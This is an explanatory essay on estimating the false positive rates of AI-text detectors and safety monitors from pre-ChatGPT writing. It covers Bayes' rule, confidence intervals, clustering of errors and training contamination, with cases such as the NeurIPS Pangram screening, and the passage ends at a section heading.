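# Estimating the False Positive Rate of AI Monitors from Old Benign Data

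## What a monitor's false positive rate is and why old data is used to measure it

An AI monitor is a classifier that flags some of the items it processes. Some monitors, called detectors, flag text as AI-generated, and schools, publishers and conferences buy them as commercial services. Others flag an AI system's outputs or actions as unsafe, such as a reply with instructions for making a poison or a software agent's command that would wipe a disk. Either kind can miss an item it should have flagged. It can also flag a benign item, which is called a false positive.

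When a monitor checks student essays, a false positive may amount to accusing an innocent student of cheating. Anyone who plans to act on a monitor's flags therefore needs to know how often it makes this mistake, and measuring that requires items that are certainly benign. For text, the easiest source is writing from before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI-generated prose became common. Researchers run the detector on this old writing and treat the fraction flagged as its false positive rate today. This relies on the strong assumption that the detector errs as often on current human writing as it does on old writing.

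### Scores, thresholds and counts

Most monitors give each item a score, commonly between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more like AI-generated or unsafe material. The vendor or user sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every item whose score reaches it. Raising the threshold reduces both correct and incorrect flags.

Suppose a university collects 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200, and a detector sorts them like this:

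| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Human-written | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 294 | 9,706 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the monitor flags, here 98 of 9,800 human essays, or 1%. Medical writers usually quote its complement, the specificity, which here is 99%. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated or unsafe items that the monitor flags, here 196 of 200, or 98%. That sensitivity is realistic for a good detector on unedited AI text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the commercial detector Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of AI passages at a threshold of 0.5, depending on which model wrote them. Prevalence is the share of all items that are AI-generated or unsafe, 2% in the table. The flag rate is the share of all items that the monitor flags,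 here 2.94%.

The university sees only the bottom row, so it knows that 294 essays were flagged but not that they split into 196 and 98.

An FPR means little without the detector's sensitivity. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, gives the example of a detector that labels every text authentic, which never produces a false positive but is useless. A detector's score can also be misread. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a hypothetical instructor who pastes in an essay and gets back "98% AI-generated". That number could be a rescaled model output, a percentile, or the fraction of sentences that look AI-like. Even a score that the vendor has calibrated as a probability depends on an assumed prevalence of AI text, so a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts will give the wrong probabilities in a class where few students used AI.

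### From an error rate to false accusations

The FPR starts from human essays and gives the share that get a flag. An instructor holding a flagged essay needs the reverse, the chance that AI wrote it. Bayes' rule connects the two. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the probability that AI wrote a flagged essay is

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all essays that are both AI-written and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all essays that are flagged. For the university's essays, the numerator is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Human essays add 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 to the denominator, so the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written is 0.0196 / 0.0294, or two thirds. The other third of flagged essays were written by innocent students, even though the detector flags only 1% of human essays.

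With an FPR of 0.01%, the same 9,800 human essays yield about one false flag instead of 98, and AI wrote roughly 99.5% of the flagged essays. A vendor could truthfully advertise either rate as "1% or less", although acting on every flag would wrong about 100 times as many people at the higher rate.

Sensitivity has much less influence on the result. If the 1% detector caught only 80% of the AI essays, the probability would fall from 67% to 62%. Prevalence matters a great deal. In Schnell's example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the share of flags that are correct rises from about 16% when AI wrote 1% of the essays to 95% when AI wrote half of them. In a class where nobody used AI, every flag is false, however low the FPR.

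### The NeurIPS rejections

Conferences already act on such flags. In 2026, the chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs screened the submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of them, 18.4% of the total, without sending them to reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). They said they would reject another 123 the same way unless the authors showed how they had written them.

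Pangram 3.3.2 split each paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimated the probability that each window contained AI text, and flagged windows where the probability exceeded 0.75. A paper's score was the percentage of its windows that were flagged. On the first pass, 273 of 969 papers scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high, since audits had put Pangram's FPR below 0.1%. To rule out widespread errors, they ran the detector on 159 papers from the 2022 edition of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, because those papers predate ChatGPT and resemble position papers in style. All 159 scored below 50%.

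The chairs then shortened the windows to about 100 words, so that a little AI text would affect the scores of less of the text around it, and set the cut-offs. At a score of 90%, they rejected the paper outright. At 80%, they rejected it if there were other grounds for suspicion, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors, and otherwise demanded evidence. A score of 50% was enough if the authors had declared no AI use or had made no declaration.

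That last rule, which accounted for 22 of the rejections, is reasonable if the flags are right, since the declaration is then false. But if a flag is wrong, an author who truthfully declared no AI use could lose the paper at a score of 50%, while one who admitted to using AI was safe up to 80%. The defence of the rule is that wrong flags are very rare. If an FPR of 0.1% held for whole papers, the chairs could expect to wrong about one author among 969 even if all of them had complied; at 2% it would be about nineteen. The rule's fairness therefore depends heavily on the FPR, and part of the evidence for that rate was a set of papers four years old.

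### Certifying human writing by its date

The FPR is hard to measure on submissions from the same year. To count a flag as false, someone has to know, independently of the monitor, that the item is benign. Such an item is called a known negative. Recent writing includes few known negatives, because almost anyone could have used AI and the finished text seldom shows whether they did.

An author's statement is weak evidence that a text was written without AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. From 2023 on, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, yet in the 2025 cycle GPTZero classed at least one essay as AI-written, with high confidence, for 56% of applicants. Either a majority signed a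 false statement or the detector fails badly on recent essays. The first explanation is far more plausible because GPTZero flagged virtually no one in the three cycles before ChatGPT. Each application held five essays and a single flag was enough, so the error rate per applicant could be nearly five times the rate per essay, which makes the near-absence of early flags stronger evidence that the detector rarely errs on human writing. Expert judgement cannot replace essays of known origin either. Admissions officers who judged a sample of the essays agreed with GPTZero only loosely, and even that comparison takes the detector's verdict as the truth.

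Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had the same difficulty with published abstracts. At a threshold of 0.5, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Karr and colleagues call these figures flag rates rather than false positive rates because nobody recorded which authors had used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or Pangram may make more errors on theological prose as people now write it, and we can't tell which from the flags alone.

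The date of a text seems to solve this problem. Before the end of 2022 hardly anyone had a tool that could write a passable essay or legal document, so a person must have written any text from that time, and any flag on it is an error. The FPR is then the number of flags divided by the number of old texts. Nobody has to label the texts or trust anyone's word about who wrote them, and archives hold practically unlimited amounts of old text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, reasoned this way in June 2026 when it tested three detectors on 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, uses the same method. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of its 200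 texts from before 2022, which gives a false positive rate of zero.

American court records provide an example of the method. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) drew 200 federal civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from each year between 2019 and 2026. They ran the detector Pangram on each complaint and counted it as flagged if Pangram gave any positive probability of AI generation. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, or about 0.1%, and 66 of the 800 from 2023 onwards. The yearly count rose from 2 in 2023 to 36 in the early months of 2026.

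Shah and Levy use the single early flag to estimate the detector's FPR on complaints, and they attribute the later rise to real use of AI. This is hard to dispute for 2026, because the FPR on complaints would have to have risen from 0.1% to 18% to account for the 36 flags in 200. The 2023 figure is much less certain, because an FPR of only 0.5% would be enough to account for one of that year's two flags. An old baseline can therefore be enough to establish a large trend but not to show whether a particular complaint was wrongly flagged, which is what matters to the person who filed it.

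### A larger test set and the policy cap

Jabarian and Imas built a broader set of old texts for comparing detectors. They took 1,992 human passages from six public datasets: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. All date from before 2020, and the novels from before 2000. For each passage, they had four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) write a counterpart of similar length and content. They used the human passages to measure each detector's FPR and the AI counterparts to measure the share of AI text it misses.

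At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged about 0.1%, and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, flagged 95%. The comparison is not quite fair because a score of 0.5 means different things in different products. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that the user first set a "policy cap", the highest FPR the user will tolerate, such as 0.5%. The user then adjusts each detector's threshold until its FPR on the test passages falls within the cap, and compares how much AI text the detectors still catch.

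Tightening the cap on the FPR can sharply increase the share of AI text a detector misses. GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI passages under a 1% cap, depending on the model that wrote them, but missed all of them under a 0.5% cap. The likely reason is that GPTZero's scores cluster at the ends of its scale. Its FPR was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages must have scored roughly as high as AI text does, and a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them also misses all the AI text. Pangram missed at most 0.35% of the AI passages from any model under the 0.5% cap.

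A cap on the FPR rightly leaves the decision to the person who must answer for false accusations. Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict one for education. But the cap limits errors only on the passages used to set the threshold, and its effect on other passages can only be inferred. The size of the test set also limits how precisely a cap can be applied. When Jabarian and Imas set a cap of 0.01%, Pangram's FPR was 0.05%, five times the limit. That was a single flag among 1,992 passages, the lowest rate above zero that a set of that size can measure.

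### The inference in four premises

A user of a monitor wants to know the probability that the version now running will flag a benign item drawn from the material it now receives. A version, in this sense, is one fixed combination of model, threshold and text processing. What the old data provide is the fraction of some old items that some version flagged. To get from that fraction to the probability, one has to assume that:

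1. the old items are truly benign;
2. the monitor has not learned from them;
3. they resemble what it judges now;
4. the version tested is the version in use.

Testing more old text does not solve any of these problems. It makes the measured fraction more precise, but that fraction can still differ from the rate we want to know. For example, finding no flags in 495 passages is strong evidence about those passages, but not necessarily about other text.

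The direction of the error depends on which premise fails. If some of the old items are not benign, the monitor's correct flags on them count as false positives, and the measured FPR comes out too high. That is the safer error for someone who fears false accusations. If the old texts were in the monitor's training data with the label "human", the measured rate will probably come out too low, which is why Emily is suspicious of reports of zero false positives. Differences between old and current material can shift the rate in either direction, as can differences between versions of the monitor, including changes the vendor makes without telling anybody.

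Even two sets of old texts can differ enough to have different false positive rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of benchmark human text. The same thresholds produced rates above 1% on 30 web crawls from 2019 to 2021. The paper counts every flag from those years as false, so part of the excess may be machine-generated text that was already online. The rest would mean that ordinary web pages draw more false flags than the benchmark for reasons other than the passage of time, so the 1% figure would underestimate the detectors' errors on those pages.

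The NeurIPS screening shows that a monitor's version can easily change without any action by the vendor. The chairs published their check on the FAccT papers for Pangram's default windows of 250 to 350 words, but made their decisions using the same model with windows of about 100 words. The change probably spared some human authors, because a paper now needed flags on many more separate windows to reach a high score. Still, the result of zero false positives in 159 came from the longer windows, which the chairs did not use to reject anyone.

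## Whether old material is truly benign, and how much of it is needed

The first premise is that the old items are truly benign. Wheeler (2026), in *Pangram is good*, accepts this for all writing from before 2022, on the grounds that nobody could use earlier AI tools "in any serious way". *Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of how detectors treat academic writing by non-native speakers of English, assumes only that AI involvement was negligible in documents from 2018 to 2022.

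The smaller the error rate being measured, the more a few machine-written texts in the old data matter. Five among ten thousand hardly matter if a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, but they would far outnumber its real errors if it wrongly flags only one in 24,000.

### Machine text from before ChatGPT

Computers wrote published prose well before 2022. The Associated Press began automating its reports on company earnings in 2014, using software that filled templates with financial data. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and opened its stronger successor, GPT-3, to developers in 2020. By 2021, companies were selling marketing copy written with GPT-3. A student essay or court filing from 2020 is still very unlikely to be machine-written. Commercial web pages from 2021 are more likely to be, and web crawls contain a lot of them.

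Material from the last months of 2022 also needs care. Isley and colleagues count the 2022 admissions cycle as one of their three cycles before ChatGPT, although OpenAI released ChatGPT the day before that cycle's 1 December deadline. They reasonably argue that few applicants could have used it in a day. A tester can avoid the problem by using only material from before 2022.

Machine translation is probably more common in old archives than machine authorship. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, so a web page from 2018 may have been written in Spanish by a person and translated into English by a neural network. Flagging that page is an error if the user only wants to know whether a person composed the text, but it may not be if the user cares who chose the words. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's makers put AI translations outside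 the scope of version 4.1, so a test set with many translated pages would partly measure performance that the vendor never promised.

A page with a correct publication date can also contain newer text. Many sites now add AI-written summaries to articles from years ago, so a tester who downloads a 2015 news story today may collect the summary too. Testers can avoid this by relying on the date a copy was saved instead of the article's publication date. Epoch AI took its blog posts and fiction from snapshots that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had saved before 2022, and checked each passage word by word against the archived source.

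Text dated before 2022 was probably not written by a language model, but not every monitor looks for model-written text. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks court filings for invented citations. The agent found several real citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use. Anyone who had used those briefs as known negatives would have counted these correct findings as false positives. The problem is worse for monitors of unsafe behaviour, because an old log of AI conversations is not guaranteed to be harmless, whatever its date.

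### Which way the error runs

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the old items are machine-written, that the detector flags a fraction *s* of those, and that its true false positive rate is *f*. A tester who counts every flag as an error measures

(1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *s*

Suppose a detector has a true FPR of 0.01%, and one in a thousand items in a test set labelled as human-written is actually machine-written. If the detector catches 90% of those items, the measured FPR is 0.1%, ten times too high. If it catches none of them, perhaps because it never learned to recognise GPT-2's prose, the measured FPR is 0.00999%, which is slightly too low. Mislabelled machine text can therefore raise the measured FPR much more than it can lower it, so an upper bound on the FPR still holds, to a close approximation, despite this kind of label error. A comparison between detectors may not be valid, because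 correctly flagging early machine text raises a detector's measured FPR.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran Pangram 4, released in July 2026, on 20,100 pages from crawls before 2022, and the detector flagged two. Even if both flags were correct, recognisable machine text would be very rare on the old web. The study's main estimates, from two other detectors, put the share of pages with AI text in 2019 at 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central a site is in the web's network of links. A share of 0.8% would mean about 160 of the 20,100 pages. Pangram 4 might miss text from early generators, but GPT-2 only appeared in February 2019, so I expect most of that 2019 estimate to be detector error that the study's statistical correction failed to remove.

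When there are few flags, a tester can investigate each one by checking where the text came from, such as by finding the earliest archived copy of the page or seeing whether the site published thousands of near-identical articles. Judging by whether the text sounds machine-written is unreliable, because a reader is likely to misjudge the same human prose that a detector misclassifies. Each real false positive dismissed this way lowers the measured rate.

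### The exact interval and the rule of three

Even a perfectly clean test set leaves uncertainty, because the number of flags depends on which texts happened to be in it. If the true FPR is *f* and the texts are independent, the probability of exactly *k* flags among *n* texts is

C(*n*, *k*) × *f*^*k* × (1 − *f*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from *n*. The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works backwards from the observed count. Its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer flags would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples.

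For the federal complaints in Shah and Levy's study, *k* is 1 and *n* is 800. The measured rate is 0.125%, and the exact interval runs from 0.003% to 0.69%, or from one error in about 32,000 complaints to one in 144. Wheeler, who calls the documents briefs, gives the false positive rate as 1/800 "in this sample". The qualification matters because, at the top of the interval, a fresh batch of 200 human-written complaints would produce two or more false flags about 40% of the time. The two flags from 2023 are therefore no evidence of AI use.

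If the monitor flags none of *n* benign texts, the lower end of the interval for its false positive rate *f* is zero. The probability of no flags is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the "rule of three". The bound is one-sided, so all of the 5% risk of error is on the upper side. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is nearer 3.7/*n*.

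For the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?*, which come from RAID, a public benchmark for detectors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%. In the university with 9,800 human essays, a rate that high would mean about 146 false flags. One-sided 95% bounds for several tests of Pangram, treating every text as independent, look like this:

| Old texts | Flags | Upper bound on FPR | One error in |
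|---|---|---|---|
| 159 FAccT papers (NeurIPS chairs) | 0 | 1.9% | 54 |
| 200 benchmark texts (*Synthetic Sources?*) | 0 | 1.5% | 67 |
| 495 passages (Epoch AI) | 0 | 0.60% | 166 |
| 800 complaints (Shah and Levy) | 1 | 0.59% | 169 |
| 1,992 passages (Jabarian and Imas) | 0 | 0.15% | 665 |
| 20,100 web pages (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*) | 2 | 0.031% | 3,200 |

The tests used different versions of Pangram, so the rows should not be pooled. A larger test with one flag can support as tight an upper bound on the false positive rate as a smaller test with none.

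Vendors' reported rates also need to be read alongside their sample sizes. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the vendor's documentation for that version, lists an FPR of 0.00% for both speeches and movie scripts. The sample of 1,058 speeches supports a rate below 0.28%, and the sample of 9,989 scripts supports a rate below 0.03%. The documentation also lists 0.17% for academic writing that had gone through Google Translate, against 0.02% for academic writing in English. This difference is weak evidence that translation causes false positives, because there were only 600 translated texts and 0.17% is a single flag. If translation made no difference, a sample that size would still produce at least one flag about 11% of the time.

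### What it takes to support one in 10,000

By the rule of three, showing that a detector's FPR is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean texts with no flags. In practice it takes more. A detector whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would make three errors on average in 30,000 texts, and would get through without any only 5% of the time. Even a detector twice as good as the claim would pass only 22% of the time. A sensible test therefore allows for a few errors and uses more texts:

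| Flags observed | Clean texts needed to support an FPR below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

*Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to Pangram 4, whose makers report a false positive rate of 1 in 24,000. Supporting that claim would take about 73,000 human texts with no flags, and the largest independent test Kharisma found had 1,992. The independent tests are much too small to confirm the claim, but they don't contradict it. Cost is partly why they are so small. Kharisma cites a group at TU Darmstadt that left Pangram out of a comparison because testing the commercial detectors would have cost over $1,500.

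Old archives could easily supply 77,500 texts. It is much harder to supply that many independent ones.

### 495 passages by 99 authors

The bound of 0.60% for Epoch AI's test assumes that the detector's errors on the 495 passages are independent. But the passages came from 99 authors, five from each, sometimes with more than one from the same work. If a detector misclassifies one passage by a novelist with a very regular style, it will probably misclassify the others too. Epoch AI acknowledges that the human passages are not fully independent.

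Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. With *m* passages from each author it is

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between errors on passages by the same author. It is 0 if those errors are unrelated, and 1 if the detector always flags either all of an author's passages or none. The effective sample size is the number of passages divided by the design effect, and using it in the rule of three gives an approximate bound.

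| Correlation *ρ* | Design effect | Effective passages | Upper bound on FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 495 | 0.60% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 165 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 99 | 3.0% |

Originality.ai's results could be used to check which row is right. Pangram and GPTZero made no errors, so their results contain no information about whether errors cluster. Originality.ai flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages, which came from 33 authors. If those flags fell on 16 different authors, clustering is weak, and if they fell on four, it is very strong. Epoch AI has published its data, so this is easy to check, although the answer may not hold for the other two detectors.

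There is reason to expect false positives to cluster somewhat by writer. Kharisma read a few hundred complaints from people who said Pangram had flagged their own writing, and thought they shared a style of prose more than a level of skill. One came from a writing teacher who writes comedy and repeatedly tightens every line. These are anecdotes, and nobody can verify that each complainant wrote without AI, but they fit the guess that a detector reacts to stylistic habits that a writer carries from one text to the next.

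Counting authors instead of passages is a cautious way to avoid guessing *ρ*. None of the 99 authors had a passage flagged by Pangram or GPTZero, so if they were a random sample, at most about 3% of such authors would have at least one of five passages flagged. For fiction alone, with 33 authors, the bound is 8.7%. Sampling one passage from each of 495 authors would have required the same number of scans and made the 0.60% bound much easier to defend.

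### Pangram 4's million web texts

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the new detector's false positive rate as 0.0041%. Utomo (2026), in *Pangram 4*, cites the vendor's model card for the underlying counts of 41 flags among 1,000,000 English texts from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Kharisma gives the published 95% interval as 0.0032% to 0.0050%.

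The exact interval for 41 flags in a million is 0.0029% to 0.0056%, which is wider than the published one. The usual approximate formulas also give a wider interval. The published range amounts to 41 flags plus or minus 9, which would have a coverage of about 84%. The correction makes little practical difference, since it raises the upper limit on the detector's error rate from one in 20,000 texts to one in 18,000. If flags cluster within websites, as they did in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the true interval is wider still.

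With a million texts, sampling error matters less than where the texts came from. FineWeb includes pages crawled after ChatGPT's release, but it records when each page was fetched, so a tester can restrict the sample to earlier ones. The abstract of the technical report gives the rate but not the age of the texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 7% of .com pages contained AI text by early 2024. If 1% of the million had been .com pages from that time, about 700 of them would have contained AI text, and Pangram 4 would surely have flagged more than the 41 it did. So nearly all the pages must be older, or else someone removed the AI text first. In that case the method of removal matters, because filtering with an earlier version of Pangram would also have removed many of the human texts most likely to be falsely flagged.

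When the FPR is this low, a few mislabeled pages can change the estimate substantially. Twenty machine-written pages from 2021, among a million, would account for half of the flags, and Pangram 4's real FPR would be about 0.002%. The estimate could also be too low if the detector learned from similar pages. For version 3.3, Masrour and colleagues distinguish "in-domain" tests, on unused examples from the same datasets as the training data, from "out-of-domain" tests, on sources kept entirely out of training. If Pangram trained on other FineWeb pages, the million texts are an in-domain test, and 0.0041% may understate the FPR on essays or court filings.

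Pangram 4 had an even lower false positive rate in other languages, flagging 14 of 996,273 texts, or 0.0014%. The exact confidence interval, 0.0008% to 0.0024%, doesn't overlap with the English one, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The detector may just flag both human and AI text less often in those languages, since Utomo also reports that it misses 1.24% of AI text across 18 languages, against 0.34% in English.

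Utomo and Kharisma both wrote in August 2026 that nobody outside the company had tested Pangram 4. It has since flagged two of 20,100 old web pages in an outside check. The vendor's rate of 0.0041% would produce about 0.8 flags in that sample, so the result is consistent with that rate, but also with one almost nine times as high.

### What counts as one error

Several of these detectors can label a document "mixed" if it seems partly human and partly AI-generated. Utomo explains that Pangram 4 labels a document human if it attributes at least 90% of the characters to a person, AI if it classes at least 80% as AI-generated, and mixed otherwise. Pangram counts a mixed verdict on a purely human test text as an error, so the detector fails on such a text if it attributes less than 90% of the characters to a person. This standard is much stricter than the NeurIPS chairs' check on old FAccT papers,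 which a paper with 45% of its windows flagged would have passed.

Whether a mixed verdict counts as a flag does not always matter much. Isley and colleagues counted an essay only if GPTZero called it AI-written with high confidence, but their main results were qualitatively similar under looser standards, including one that counted mixed verdicts. In Epoch AI's test, the choice did not affect the FPR because neither Pangram nor GPTZero called any human passage mixed. It did affect the miss rate. Pangram missed 10.1% of the AI passages that imitated a particular author's style if mixed verdicts count as misses, but only 6.1% if they count as catches. An advertiser could report the lower miss rate with an FPR that ignores mixed verdicts, but no one could follow a policy that treats mixed verdicts both ways. A school that investigates mixed essays has to count them as flags in both rates.

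The false positive rate also depends on whether one counts passages, documents or people. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of windows and a paper has 50 windows. If errors on different windows are independent, 4.9% of human-written papers will have at least one flagged window, and practically none will have at least 90% of their windows flagged. If the detector errs on either all of a paper's windows or none, 0.1% of papers will have every window flagged and the rest will have no flags. So one can't convert a rate per window into a rate per document without knowing how errors cluster within documents. A test on 500-word excerpts also doesn't establish the rate for whole papers, because Pangram can label the same paragraph differently depending on the text around it.

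A student's risk of being falsely flagged accumulates over a whole education. Kharisma quotes an academic who estimates that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of writing in four years. If a university scanned all of them with an FPR of 1 in 10,000 and errors were independent, between 5% and 10% of honest students would face at least one false flag. If errors instead depend on a writer's style, fewer students would be affected, but the same ones would be flagged repeatedly. Their instructors would naturally take a second flag as confirmation of the first, even though it might mostly be a repeat of the same error.

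## When the detector may have been trained on the test material

If a vendor trained its detector on an old text labeled "human", the detector's verdict on that text is poor evidence of its error rate. This overlap between training and test material is called contamination. It came up in 2026, when readers argued over whether Pangram was right to flag a winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. One reader pointed out that Pangram had not flagged the winners from earlier years. Another replied that Pangram had almost certainly trained on those stories, so its verdicts on them proved little. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues note in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) that the misconduct charge against the flagged winner failed.

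### Items, sources and periods

*Scanning for Pangram errors*, a 2026 blog post by someone who runs a community for romance readers, gives an extreme version of the second reader's worry. Its hypothetical detector labels a text human if it recognises it as a work from before ChatGPT, and labels everything else AI. The detector would never make a mistake on old published writing and would catch all AI text, but it would also flag every new essay by an honest student.

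How this detector fails depends on how it recognises old writing. It might have memorised individual texts, learned which sources or genres its human examples came from (such as Wikipedia or product reviews), or learned what writing from before 2022 generally looks like. The table gives the FPR of three imaginary detectors, each relying entirely on one of these cues.

| What the detector accepts as human | Old texts it trained on | Other old texts, familiar source | Old texts, unfamiliar source | New human texts, familiar source |
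|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exact texts it trained on | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anything from a source it trained on | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Anything that looks older than 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All three detectors correctly classify the old texts they trained on. The one that relies on exact texts and the one that relies on period would also flag recent AI text, so both would score perfectly on a benchmark that pairs old human writing with new AI writing. The one that relies on source would classify AI-written reviews as human if it had trained on human reviews, and a benchmark with AI text in the same genres would reveal this error.

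Real detectors are far better than this, and they probably learn mostly real differences between human and AI prose. But even a little memorization matters when the claimed error rate is one in 10,000.

### How hard-negative mining draws on the archives

Vendors have a good reason to train on as much old writing as they can get. Pangram says that its initial dataset did not contain enough signal to take the model from 99% accuracy to 99.999%. Most texts are easy to classify, so a random sample contains few of the difficult ones from which the model could still learn. Pangram's solution is hard-negative mining, which means searching large collections of human writing for texts that the detector wrongly flags and training on those. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe the procedure for an early version:

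1. They gathered about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, and set aside about 4 million of them for testing.
2. They trained a first model on a random sample of about 40,000 examples per domain, such as news or reviews. For each human text, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", an AI text on the same topic and of similar length.
3. They ran this model over the rest of the human documents and collected the ones it flagged.
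4. They took up to 10,000 of these errors from each domain, generated mirrors for them, and added both to the training set.
5. They retrained the model and repeated the search until the results stopped improving.

The average FPR across domains fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

Contamination from this procedure can ruin a test even when only a small share of the test documents entered training, because those are the documents the detector used to get wrong. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of an archive of a million documents, and the vendor adds those 10,000 documents to the training set. If the next model only memorises them, its FPR on new writing is still 1%. But a tester who samples the archive will find no errors, even though 99% of it never entered training.

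Emi and Spero's figures suggest that one round of the search could add every misclassified news article outside the held-out documents to the training set. Their pool had 500,000 news articles, and the first model flagged 0.55% of news, or about 2,750 articles, which is below the limit of 10,000. The 15 million reviews would have yielded about 270,000 errors, far more than one round could use.

Emi and Spero's results on held-out documents are good evidence against pure memorisation. These documents were never used in mining, yet the FPR on them fell from 5.34% to 0.05% for Wikipedia and from 1.81% to 0.02% for reviews, so the model must have learned something that carries over to texts it had not seen. Some of the drop could still come from near-copies, since Emi and Spero remark that reviews are often very similar to each other. The held-out documents also came from the same sources and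 years as the training documents, so the low rates may not hold for other kinds of writing or for writing from today.

Pangram still takes its known human text from 2021 and earlier, according to its explainer *How does Pangram work?* This keeps unlabelled AI text out of the human half of the training set, where it would train the detector to classify AI prose as human. But it also means the detector learns nothing directly about how people have written since. Mirroring reduces this problem because each AI double matches its human source in length, tone and topic, so a dated topic doesn't show which text is human. But the doubles come from recent language models, so any phrase that has become common since 2021 will appear mostly in the AI text. Pangram acknowledges that it will have to adjust as language changes.

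### In-domain, out-of-domain and public benchmarks

The documentation for Pangram 3.3 reports results on in-domain tests from familiar sources, out-of-domain tests from unfamiliar ones, and external benchmarks. Masrour and colleagues say nobody should trust external benchmarks as a current measure after their release, because they "can be trivially trained on". That warning applies to many of the tests outsiders have run. The documentation lists RAID, the source of the human texts in *Synthetic Sources?*, among its external benchmarks. Jabarian and Imas used public datasets that included novels and Amazon reviews, and the pool Emi and Spero mined in 2024 contained 7 million books and 15 million reviews. Some overlap is quite possible, but outsiders cannot check whether there is any.

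Pangram's own table of false positive rates does not label the datasets as in-domain or out-of-domain. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for an earlier version, lists essays, creative writing, reviews, books, Wikipedia, news, scientific papers and general web text as the main sources of human training data. The rates for news, reviews and scientific papers could therefore be in-domain. Poetry is not on the list, and version 3.1 flagged 3.50% of human poems but at most 0.17% of the human texts in any other dataset.

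Poetry fits Pangram's general account of its errors. Its *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* says the detector does best on domains that are well represented in common online training sets, and names poetry and recipes among the weakest. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because version 3.1 flagged practically no speeches or film scripts, and those aren't on the list of strongest domains either.

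Version 3.3 flagged 0.49% of the poems, apparently from the same test set of 12,769, so errors fell from about 447 to about 63. Pangram may have become much better at recognising human poetry. It may also have trained on poems from the same collection, or chosen between candidate models partly by their results on this test set. If it did either, the detector's FPR on other people's poems could have fallen by much less.

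### Forty-five scanned books

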